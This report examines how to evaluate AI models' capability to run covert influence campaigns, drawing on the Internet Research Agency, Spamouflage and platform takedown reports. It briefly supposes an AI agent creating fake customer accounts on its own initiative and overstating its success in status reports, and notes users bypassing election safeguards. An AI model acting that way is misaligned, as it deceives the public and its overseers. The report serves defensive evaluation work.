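# Evaluating AI Systems for the Capability to Run Coordinated Influence Campaigns

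## What an influence campaign is, and what an evaluation of one can measure

An influence campaign is an organized, covert effort to change what people believe or do. Online, one hidden operator usually runs many fake accounts. Each account presents a persona, an invented identity with a name, a face and often a job and a home town. The accounts post, comment and share one another's material, so that a handful of people can look like a movement. Until recently this took a paid staff, as at Russia's Internet Research Agency. Language models can now write the posts at almost no cost, and models that work as agents, using software tools for long stretches without supervision, might be able to do much of the rest. An evaluation of this ability tests, under controlled conditions, how much of a campaign a given model can plan and run.

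A small campaign that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram in late 2025 has most of the usual parts. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in Iran who ran 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Facebook Pages, aimed mainly at Americans. A core of "creators", with invented personas such as an American political scientist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist, posted criticism of Israel and US foreign policy. A larger group of cruder "amplifiers" liked and commented on those posts to make them look popular. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but Meta found hardly any engagement from real communities.

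Much legitimate activity can look like an influence campaign. Political campaigns routinely ask their supporters to post in concert, as the researcher Shannon McGregor points out in a passage quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. This is open advocacy, because the supporters are real and speak for themselves. Platforms forbid disguising who is behind the posts. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines coordinated inauthentic behavior as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its center. The definition rightly leaves out whether the posts are true, because inauthentic activity need not involve falsehood, as Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Influence Campaigns*. For example, one Russian network that Meta removed in 2026 promoted genuine Reuters and Politico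 articles about a Kremlin envoy.

Spam also relies on fake accounts, but the spammer wants a click or a sale and seldom cares what the reader believes afterwards. A single misleading post differs from a campaign because its author may be sincere and acting alone. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulated campaigns, treats influence as organized activity because a message's effect can depend on its source, its repetition and the audience's trust. Many early tests asked a model for one propaganda article, so they covered only a small part of running a campaign.

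### The stages of a campaign

Security researchers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps an attacker takes, on the theory that a defender who stops one step disrupts at least part of the attack. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) applies the idea to online abuse in general, from influence campaigns to scams and espionage. Its Online Operations Kill Chain has ten steps. The cases below come from the paper, and some involve hacking operations.

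| Link | What the operator does | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Obtains accounts, email addresses, websites or offices | An Iranian campaign created a set of purported news sites |
| Disguising assets | Makes the accounts look genuine | Iranian hackers posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor |
| Gathering information | Studies audiences, targets and topics | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
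| Coordinating and planning | Assigns work and timing | Activists in a 2017 Alabama election coordinated posting through public spreadsheets |
| Testing platform defenses | Checks what the defenders catch | Russian military intelligence sent trial phishing emails before its 2016 attack on the Clinton campaign |
| Evading detection | Sidesteps defenses again and again | An anti-vaccine network misspelled the French word for "vaccine" |
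| Indiscriminate engagement | Posts without seeking any particular audience | A Russian campaign put a blog about European politics on a forum about Pakistan's civil service |
| Targeted engagement | Puts material in front of chosen people | An Iranian campaign used hashtags about Scottish independence |
| Compromising assets | Takes over other people's accounts | The Ghostwriter campaign broke into email to reach social media accounts |
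| Enabling longevity | Survives or rebuilds after removal | The Russian campaign Doppelganger created hundreds of web domains after Meta blocked its first set |

Most earlier kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins put accounts first, because on social media an operator generally needs an account to do reconnaissance. They also describe the links as modular, meaning that a campaign can skip some of them. PeaceData, a fake news outlet that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, hired real freelance journalists and left no evidence of indiscriminate posting or stolen accounts. Some real campaigns would therefore fail a test that required all ten links.

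The last link deserves close attention from evaluators. After a takedown, in which a platform removes a network it judges to be coordinated and fake, persistent operators usually try to come back. The Iranian operators returned to Instagram quickly, but Meta saw them give up elaborate personas for speed and volume, and the new accounts did little except comment. A campaign can therefore survive a takedown but lose quality. A model that can invent a new biography in seconds might not face the same trade-off, although this is an untested guess. Nimmo and Hutchins also propose counting a returning network as a new campaign when the operator has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising accounts. Evaluators need a rule like this to report how long a model kept a campaign going.

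The Iranian campaign started on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram only in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). Operators often spend months making accounts credible before they push a message, and a test that lasts an afternoon cannot include that work.

The Kill Chain has limits as a template for testing AI. It was built for investigators, so it covers only behavior that an outsider can observe and leaves out the operator's strategic goals. It was also designed mainly for cases in which both the operator and the target are human. An evaluator is in nearly the opposite position to an investigator, because they can read every plan the model writes but usually have no real platform or public to test the model on.

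DISARM, the main alternative, covers more of the operator's side. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* page traces it to workshops that began in 2017 and lists the European Union, the United Nations and NATO among its users. It sorts a campaign into four phases (plan, prepare, execute and assess), then into tactics and numbered techniques, so that analysts working in different languages can record the same behavior under the same code. The *Tactics index* includes persisting despite takedowns. It also lists assessing effectiveness as a separate step, which the Kill Chain does not. This step is useful for testing an AI agent, which has to notice what is failing and change course. But DISARM draws on hypothetical techniques as well as historical ones, so a test built from its full list could reward a model for things no known operator has done.

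### Output, reach and effect

A campaign can succeed in its output, its reach or its effect. Output is the accounts, posts, videos and comments that the operator produces. Reach is the number of real people who see that output. Effect is the change in what those people believe or do. Reach depends partly on output, and effect partly on reach, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

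Doppelganger is a clear example of a campaign that produces a lot of content but reaches few people. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes it as a high-volume, low-quality campaign whose advertisements Meta's automated systems typically block before anyone sees them. Better material does not necessarily increase reach. Another Russian network in the same report invented a think tank, with a pseudo-scientific index and AI-generated videos of its nonexistent analysts, and spent about $6,400 on advertising. Its Pages had about 200 followers. A network run from France and Spain, which used locally branded Pages and patriotic advertisements, spent a little over three times as much and had about 184,200 followers. Follower counts are only a rough guide to reach, since a follower may be another fake account or a person who never sees the posts.

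The term "engagement" can mislead, because Nimmo and Hutchins use it for any attempt to interact with outsiders, successful or not. Their example is Spamouflage, a Chinese campaign whose posts typically drew no response from beyond its own accounts. Authentic engagement, meaning replies, shares and follows from real people outside the campaign's network, is a more useful measure for an evaluator. But it doesn't show how much the fake accounts contributed to a story's spread, and they may contribute little even when a story spreads widely. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, a September 2026 paper on how posts spread, describes the actual influence of coordinated accounts on that process as largely unexplored.

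In 2020 Ben Nimmo proposed what has become the usual yardstick for reach, in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

- Category One: the campaign stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it spreads to several communities on one platform, or to one community on several platforms.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media amplify it.
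- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the scale as soon as they find a campaign, because they don't have to measure any change in the audience. But this means the lower categories record only where material spread, not what effect it had. The scale also suits campaigns designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fails for campaigns that work by building relationships or joining communities. It cites a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used Anthropic's Claude model to run political personas for clients. An operator who befriends forty well-chosen people might achieve a good deal and still be rated Category One.

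Effect is much harder to establish. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines it as the change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. If a party gains three points during a campaign against its rival, the effect is only the part of the gain that would not have occurred anyway, and nobody observes that part directly. Courchesne, Shapiro and Thange reviewed 82 studies from 1995 to 2020 for the Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, which describes the evidence as limited and scattered. More recently, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

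Some researchers think belief is the wrong thing to look for. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. They described the work in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 stories about the alleged extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Many of the stories featured a word that people had not previously used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could measure the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the word, before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted on average for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy. This is a real effect with a sensible baseline, but it is on what people talked about. A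 keyword count can also include posts by the influencers themselves and by people mocking the story. Linvill argues that the effect still matters because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they think.

A model's output is easy to count. Reach and effect are much harder to measure, because reach requires a platform with users and some form of defense, and effect requires human subjects and a control group. Testing a covert campaign on the public would cause the harm under study, so researchers use substitutes such as simulated platforms, including one that Anthropic built, and persuasion experiments with volunteers.

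### Capability, propensity and safeguards

If a tester asks a chatbot to run fifty fake accounts, a refusal shows how the chatbot responds to that request but reveals almost nothing about whether it could have run them.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it does it or agrees to do it. Propensity covers compliance with an operator's request, and the less familiar case of an agent that is given an innocent goal, such as promoting a product, and sets up fake customers on its own initiative. Safeguards are a developer's measures against misuse: refusal training, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. These categories overlap, since refusal training is a safeguard that works by lowering propensity, but they need separate tests because they can change independently. For example, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) tested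 the election safeguards of six popular AI models and showed how easily users could bypass them, but that result doesn't establish how good a campaign any of the models could then have run.

Evaluators prefer to measure capability on a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model can complete 80% of the tasks in a test but refuses 90% of requests, regardless of difficulty. It would score 8%, and a reader could mistake it for an incapable model. An operator who found a way around the refusals could get it to complete 80% of the tasks. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the operator can train the refusals away.

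On its own, the helpful-only score overstates the immediate danger, because most operators cannot obtain a helpful-only model from a closed developer. It can also understate what the model can do if the evaluators give it poor tools or too little time. A weak harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and an environment to act in, can hide a capability as thoroughly as a refusal can.

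### Uplift, and what to compare it with

A model could score well on every task and still make little difference to an operator who already has good writers. Uplift is how much more an operator achieves with the model than with other available tools. The standard way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group gets the model and a similar group does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of companies' safety plans, criticizes one plan for basing its danger thresholds on "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools without specifying how much uplift counts as material. Those thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks, but a threshold for influence campaigns would also need to specify the amount.

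How much a model appears to help an influence campaign depends heavily on the baseline. Operators without the newest model can still hire writers, rent fake accounts, use older automation and download open-weight models. If the baseline is a lone amateur with none of these, almost any current model would look transformative. A state agency with trained staff might mainly save money or cover more languages. Because public tools keep improving, a model's uplift over them can shrink even if the model doesn't change.

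Field evidence can supplement trials. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how generative AI affected a working campaign after a propaganda site with ties to Russia adopted it. Such a study is more realistic than a laboratory trial with volunteers. But the operator chose when to adopt the tools, and may have changed its staff, budget or targets at about the same time.

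An evaluation is more useful when it measures which parts of a campaign a model can do, for how long, with how much human help, and against what resistance from platforms and the target audience. A single verdict that the model "can run an influence campaign" would hide most of these distinctions.

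## The Internet Research Agency: a campaign run by people

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts before and after the 2016 US presidential election, when language models could not yet write convincing posts. Investigators later published unusually detailed evidence about its staff, budget and working methods. An evaluator can use that evidence to estimate how much human work a model would have to replace.

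The evidence has weak points. Prosecutors drew on internal documents for two US Department of Justice filings from 2018, the February indictment *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* and *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, a complaint against the chief accountant. Both contain allegations rather than court findings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) introduced a longer account, which takes much of its workplace detail from press interviews with former employees and from leaked files.

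### Staff, shifts and cost

The IRA employed hundreds of people in St. Petersburg, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, IT and finance. By April 2014 it had set up a unit aimed at American audiences, sometimes called the "translator project", which had more than 80 employees by July 2016. Employees called "specialists" ran the unit's personas. They worked in day and night shifts so that their posts appeared at plausible hours for Americans, and managers gave them lists of US holidays. In June 2014 two employees toured nine states to gather intelligence.

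Former employees remember heavy quotas. Ludmila Savchuk had to produce five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift, according to press reports cited by the Senate Intelligence Committee. The comments went on colleagues' posts, so most of this output passed between the IRA's own accounts. Leaked documents from 2014 list other targets. Each blogger was to maintain six Facebook accounts with at least three posts a day, and to gain 500 subscribers by the end of the first month. On Twitter, the target was ten accounts and 50 tweets a day.

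The American unit seems to have worked more slowly. In the summer of 2016 it posted a little over 1,000 pieces of content a week, or roughly a dozen per employee. The two counts may define a piece of content differently, but American posts probably also took more preparation. One former employee said that staff had to study tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans argue online. Another said that applicants to the Facebook department took a test of their English and their grasp of American politics, and that those hired earned twice as much as other workers. Posts per day is therefore a poor human baseline for an AI test, because a model could meet Savchuk's quota in minutes without doing the harder work of learning how Americans argue.

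The IRA spent only part of its budget on the American campaign. Its monthly budget passed $1.25 million in September 2016, and the accountant's records show spending of about $12 million over the year. This money paid for Project Lakhta, a wider program that also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and Europeans. Former employees said in 2015 that English-language staff could earn about $1,000 a month. As a rough estimate, 80 people in the American unit would cost $80,000 a month at that rate, or about 6% of the September budget. The true figure was higher, because this leaves out managers, IT, rent and the better pay in the Facebook department. Still, an evaluator who compared a model's running costs with the full $12 million would greatly exaggerate the saving.

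In the first half of 2018, the accountant recorded about $66,000 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, less than 1% of the proposed budget for those months.

The IRA's dependence on human labor also shows in its posting data. In late 2018 Twitter published the posts of 3,841 accounts that it linked to the IRA, including 2.9 million tweets in English, and researchers have since used such releases to train detection methods. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) found that these accounts posted 35% less on Russian public holidays. A campaign run by a model would not need to slow down on those days.

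### Personas and internal review

IRA managers told staff how many accounts to run and which role each should play. A main account published material, and auxiliary accounts promoted it through links and reposts. The Iranian network that Meta removed in 2025 had a similar division between creators and amplifiers.

Main accounts could take a long time to pay off. The US Department of Justice gives dates for several personas in the complaint against the accountant:

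| Persona | Account created | Later activity |
|---|---|---|
| "Helen Christopherson", Facebook | May 2015 | Contacted American groups about rallies and protests from March 2016 to July 2017 |
| "Bertha Malone", Facebook | June 2015 | Set up an anti-immigration page in January 2016; wrote over 400 posts from December 2016 to August 2017 |
| "Rachell Edison", Facebook | September 2016 | Wrote over 700 posts, mainly on gun rights, from December 2016 to May 2017 |
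| "Luisa Haynes", Twitter | March 2017 | Posted over 2,000 tweets and had 55,000 followers a year later |

Prosecutors chose these examples to support a criminal charge, so the table doesn't show what a typical account did, or how much work went into the quiet months. But the operators of Bertha Malone's page most likely thought the results were worth waiting for. In one week of July 2017, two years after the persona first appeared, the page reached nearly 1.4 million people, and about 131,000 of them engaged with it.

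Much of the work in between had no obvious political content. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that operatives spent most of their effort making their personas credible, often with harmless posts for like-minded users. For example, the Facebook page "Army of Jesus" had more than 216,000 followers and carried mostly posts about faith. A week before the election, operatives used it to claim that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day they went back to posting about religion. Only about 7% of the IRA's Facebook posts and 6% of its tweets named Clinton or Donald Trump. A grader who scored each post for persuasiveness would rate most of them low and miss their role in making the personas credible.

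Managers tracked the audience size, likes, comments and reposts this work drew, and checked whether posts looked as if Americans had written them. In September 2016 a reviewer told the specialist running the Facebook group "Secured Borders" that it had too few posts criticizing Clinton. By August 2017 the process had become more formal. Staff working on the same group summarized American news articles, proposed a line to take on each one and recorded whether that line was approved.

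An evaluator could turn this routine into a long task for an AI agent. The agent would keep a persona's biography and opinions consistent over several simulated months, post mainly about ordinary life, follow the news, and revise its work in response to a reviewer or audience figures. The task would test memory and judgment as well as writing. A simulation can run those months in a few hours of computing, but it can't show whether real people would come to trust the persona over the same months.

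Some of the IRA's work happened outside social media feeds. Its staff wrote privately to American activists, and one in Texas advised them to focus on "purple states", where neither party dominates. The staff then organized rallies across Florida in August 2016. According to the US Department of Justice, advertisements for the rallies reached over 59,000 Facebook users in the state, and more than 8,300 clicked on them. The IRA also paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. To arrange this, the staff had to persuade particular people in private messages, work that counts of posts and followers would not measure.

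### Whether the campaign changed attitudes or votes

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on the 2016 election itself. It uses a panel of 1,496 American Twitter users whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in April 2016 and again just before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in total, and searched them for accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

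The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one IRA post in their feeds. But 1% of the panel, only about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median feed contained no posts from Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the IRA's campaign mostly reached people already likely to vote for Trump.

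Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as upbringing. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's ideology, their positions on eight political issues, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Exposure was also unrelated to voting. The central estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

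An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), looked at people who interacted with IRA accounts, for example by liking a post or following an account. It used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who often used Twitter, conducted in October and November 2017. It found no substantial effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political opinions and the political accounts people followed. The people most likely to interact with the IRA already followed mostly political accounts from their own side.

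### How far the null results go

Both studies could have missed a small effect. The main comparison by Bail and colleagues included only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the surveys, against 1,106 who did not. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts by then. The researchers partly addressed these limits with a second analysis, which covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 exposed people. They again found no effect, but they could use only one outcome, a five-point scale of political ideology.

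Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests to find how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they ruled out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, a common unit for comparing effects across surveys. This is good evidence that the IRA did not transform opinion among Twitter users, but much weaker evidence against a small effect. A large field experiment that they cite estimated the effect of targeted issue advertisements at only about 0.01 standard deviations, far below the 0.2 threshold.

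The voting result has a similar gap, because the top of its interval, 0.78 points, is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. Trump won Michigan and Pennsylvania by even less, and Clinton would have won the election with all three states. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so an effect confined to Twitter users would have moved the total vote by much less.

Both studies were observational. People choose whom to follow, and the IRA chose whom to target, so exposed and unexposed people may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Eady and colleagues also knew only which posts could have appeared in a feed, not which ones people saw. Experiments that assign messages at random, including recent ones with AI-written messages, avoid the first problem but rarely reproduce months of contact with a persona.

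The campaign may also have had a larger effect on Facebook than on Twitter. The IRA's "Blacktivist" page on Facebook drew 11.2 million engagements, and Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Eady and colleagues reply that Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users, so the campaign's relative reach on the two platforms was similar. They also cite decades of research showing that political campaigns barely change how people vote. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on Facebook, but they are indirect, since neither study measured exposure there.

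One study, by Almond and colleagues, does report an effect. It used Russian holidays as a natural experiment because these dates should not otherwise matter to an American election. On 15 holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, when the IRA posted less, the Republicans' chance of winning the presidency implied by betting markets was about one percentage point lower than on nearby days. This design could detect effects even on people who never saw an IRA post, but 15 holidays is a small sample, and betting odds reflect traders' expectations rather than votes. The study also found no holiday effect on the mood of English-language tweets, on stock markets or on early odds for the 2020 election. The result is suggestive but not strong enough to overturn the survey evidence.

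The most important lesson for evaluators is that a campaign can have 32 million potential viewers and still produce no detectable change in votes. The IRA would have scored very highly on a test that measured only reach. The null results offer only limited reassurance, however, because the campaign mostly reached committed Republicans. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates might have been different if other people had received the posts. The studies therefore do not show what effect a model would have if it were better at finding undecided voters.

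The campaign may also have had effects other than persuasion. Bail and colleagues could not test whether the IRA changed news coverage, candidates' behavior, trust in society or which issues people thought important. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, which fed doubts about the legitimacy of the election. Those doubts grew after investigators and journalists exposed the campaign, and they depended on how politicians and the public reacted. A clumsy campaign might create as much doubt as a skilled one, and a test that ends when the defenders catch the network would miss this effect.

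## Spamouflage and other Chinese police-linked campaigns

Spamouflage, a Chinese campaign that has run since at least 2019, has mostly failed to reach anyone beyond its own fake accounts. In *Spamouflage*, a report for the research firm Graphika, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) described a network of hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked protesters in Hong Kong. The name Spamouflage refers to the way the network mixes propaganda with large amounts of unrelated material (Fortune, 2024). Google calls it Dragonbridge. In 2020 the network began praising China's response to the coronavirus and then, Graphika found, publishing videos in English about American foreign policy.

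### Size and reach

In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts belonging to Spamouflage. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Threat Report*, traced the campaign to more than 50 platforms and forums, including Reddit, Pinterest and a Nigerian discussion site, and judged it the largest known cross-platform campaign. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) reports that investigators had confirmed for the first time that all this activity was one campaign, and that they had found links to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

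About 560,000 accounts followed the Facebook Pages, roughly three times the following of the French and Spanish network described earlier. But the followers came mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, while most of the posts were in Chinese and English. Meta concluded that the operators had probably bought the Pages, along with their fake followers, from spammers. The operators apparently had to fill the 15 Groups themselves, and these had fewer than ten members in total.

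Google's data on YouTube support the same conclusion. The figures below come from Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* and Butler's *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (2024).

| YouTube channels and videos that Google removed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 53,177 | Over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
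| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | Over 65% |

The share of videos with at least one view rose, but the number of real people watching may not have. Google found that almost all of the engagement came from the network's other accounts. Most of the videos were also filler with no political message, showing things like animals, food and landscapes, so the averages mostly reflect how the filler performed. Channels that Google removes early have little time to find an audience, so the low numbers reflect Google's defenses as well as the operators' skill.

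The operators were careless. One Page that had advertised lingerie in Chinese switched abruptly to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan. In September 2022, Spamouflage accounts were still announcing that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would visit Taiwan, although she had already done so in August. A current language model would avoid most mistakes of this kind, so the campaign's record is a poor guide to how well the same operators would do with one.

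Graphika's fourth report on the network did find, however, that a handful of its many accounts and channels had begun to attract real users, and that real influencers occasionally shared its posts on Twitter and YouTube. Butler also cites work by the security firm Mandiant on a small group of accounts that posed as Americans and drew more responses from apparently genuine users, mainly on X. By contrast, AI-generated newsreaders and images did not noticeably increase engagement. This suggests that a believable persona matters more than a polished video. But the more successful accounts also copied real users' posts and joined schemes for trading followers, which may explain some of their engagement.

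### Rebuilding after removal

Platforms have been removing Spamouflage accounts since 2019, often within hours of a post, but the network has always come back. By early 2024, Google had disrupted more than 175,000 instances of its activity.

The operators can return quickly because they buy accounts instead of building them. Google found that they used bulk sellers, and that some accounts had been used by other spammers and then sat idle before they began posting for Spamouflage. *#PuppetMaster* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) traced some of the campaign's fake Facebook accounts to a seller that mainly used the name Salva Store. The operators also shifted toward smaller platforms, where they could publish an article and then post links to it on Facebook. A single article could appear hundreds of times, so many companies had to act before it disappeared. This made the campaign resilient, although Nimmo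 and colleagues suspect the operators may only have been trying to meet a production quota.

The replacement accounts are often easy to recognize. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comments, sometimes with a serial number that suggests someone had copied them from a list. Researchers could follow an article from site to site by distinctive errors in its headline, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, searched Facebook for names from earlier reports on Spamouflage and found more fake pages. FDD (2024) counted 124 pages named "Denise Jones", 18 of which shared the description "Hi there, want more beer?"

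An evaluator could turn this history into a test of recovery by removing most of an AI agent's accounts partway through a simulated campaign and leaving it a limited budget for new ones. The evaluator would then measure how soon the agent resumed posting, how many of its new accounts a detector trained on the old ones could catch, and how much of its lost authentic engagement it won back. Spamouflage would do well on speed and badly on the other two measures. It would score highly on a test that counted only replacement accounts, and so would Doppelganger, whose operators apparently gave up on building an audience and concentrated on replacing basic accounts. The price of accounts also matters, because an agent with an unlimited free supply can recover from any takedown by replacing whatever accounts it loses.

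### How the police assigned and counted the work

In April 2023, four months before Meta announced its findings, US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with harassing Chinese nationals in the New York area. The officers belonged to a Beijing unit called the 912 Special Project Working Group. They remain at large, a Chinese embassy spokesperson has denied the accusations, and no court has tested the evidence. The name Spamouflage does not appear in the complaint, but *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*, a CNN investigation by O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon, reports that Meta and private researchers regard the accounts described in the complaint as part of that network.

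According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the ministry's headquarters chose topics and directed officers to produce articles and videos on them. One task in 2022 was to "work on 2022 US midterm elections and criticize American democracy". New members got a written guide to creating and maintaining fake accounts without appearing to flood a platform. According to an FBI affidavit, the wider effort involved "hundreds" of officers across the country. SC Media, citing the same affidavit, reports that the unit worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten people. The clusters that Meta studied kept Beijing office hours, with breaks for lunch and supper, so different teams probably had different routines.

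The unit tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without platforms or other users detecting them. This is a strange incentive for propagandists, because an account that nobody notices is unlikely to be caught. Many of the profiles in the complaint had no more than a dozen followers, according to Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics*. The personas could also be unconvincing. In one exchange, a supposed Facebook user in the Philippines posted a video insulting a critic of the Chinese government, and an account named "Lacey Sutton" agreed in Chinese (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

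Managers at the Internet Research Agency, by comparison, tracked audience size, likes and comments. The police unit may have done so too, since prosecutors published only a summary of its practices. Its reward scheme still illustrates a risk for test designers. An agent scored mainly on how long its accounts survive can do well by posting little that anyone would read, so survival is informative only alongside a measure of what the accounts achieved.

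### A police user's status reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case that shows more directly what operators tell their superiors. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used a ChatGPT account, since banned, mainly to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

One of the reports claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence campaigns, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, these teams reportedly ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user listed over 100 tactics, from mass posting to forged documents, and said that colleagues had experimented with open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not verify most of this, but it found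 public posts that matched several of the descriptions.

The best-documented example is a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, where the posts had almost no audience. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Other posts in November used a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag, so the operators seem to have corrected at least one mistake after the removals.

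The refusal is some evidence of ChatGPT's propensity to help but little evidence of what the operators could do, since they had other models and plenty of staff. The campaign's failure also does not show what they would have achieved with ChatGPT's help, because nobody knows how good ChatGPT's plan would have been.

OpenAI links this activity to Spamouflage, though it does not treat the two as identical. The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents under the title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appears in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. This is good evidence that the same people ran at least part of both operations. The activity also used Blogspot and Pixiv, which Spamouflage favored, but this is weaker evidence because any campaign can open accounts there.

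In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. The update also recorded that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of these responses may have come from the campaign's own accounts. The number of posts alone would therefore give a very misleading picture of the campaign's impact. Other updates claimed successes that outsiders cannot easily check, such as dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely.

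Such claims should be treated with caution because the people who make them usually benefit from reporting success. Nimmo and colleagues point out that the Russian marketing firms behind Doppelganger have a motive to exaggerate their results to keep the client paying. An AI agent could also overstate its success if its instructions or training reward favorable reports. An evaluator can check for this by asking the agent for regular status reports and comparing each claim with the test's logs. The comparison would also show whether the agent can tell when a campaign is failing, which it must do before it can improve.

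### Placing the campaigns on the Breakout Scale

OpenAI does not rate the Takaichi campaign on Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale. The table compares the evidence on the Chinese campaigns with the scale's definitions from Brookings.

| Category | What it requires | Evidence from the Chinese campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Too low for campaigns that posted on many platforms |
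| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The usual result: wide posting, with most responses from the campaign's own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | At best a few cases, such as the accounts posing as Americans, whose real engagement was mainly on X |
| Four | Amplification by mainstream media | Taiwanese media covered a January 2024 video campaign against President Tsai Ing-wen, but noted its low views |
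| Five | Amplification by prominent people | Influencers shared a few posts, though it is unclear how prominent they were |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Police officers allegedly sent death threats to a critic |

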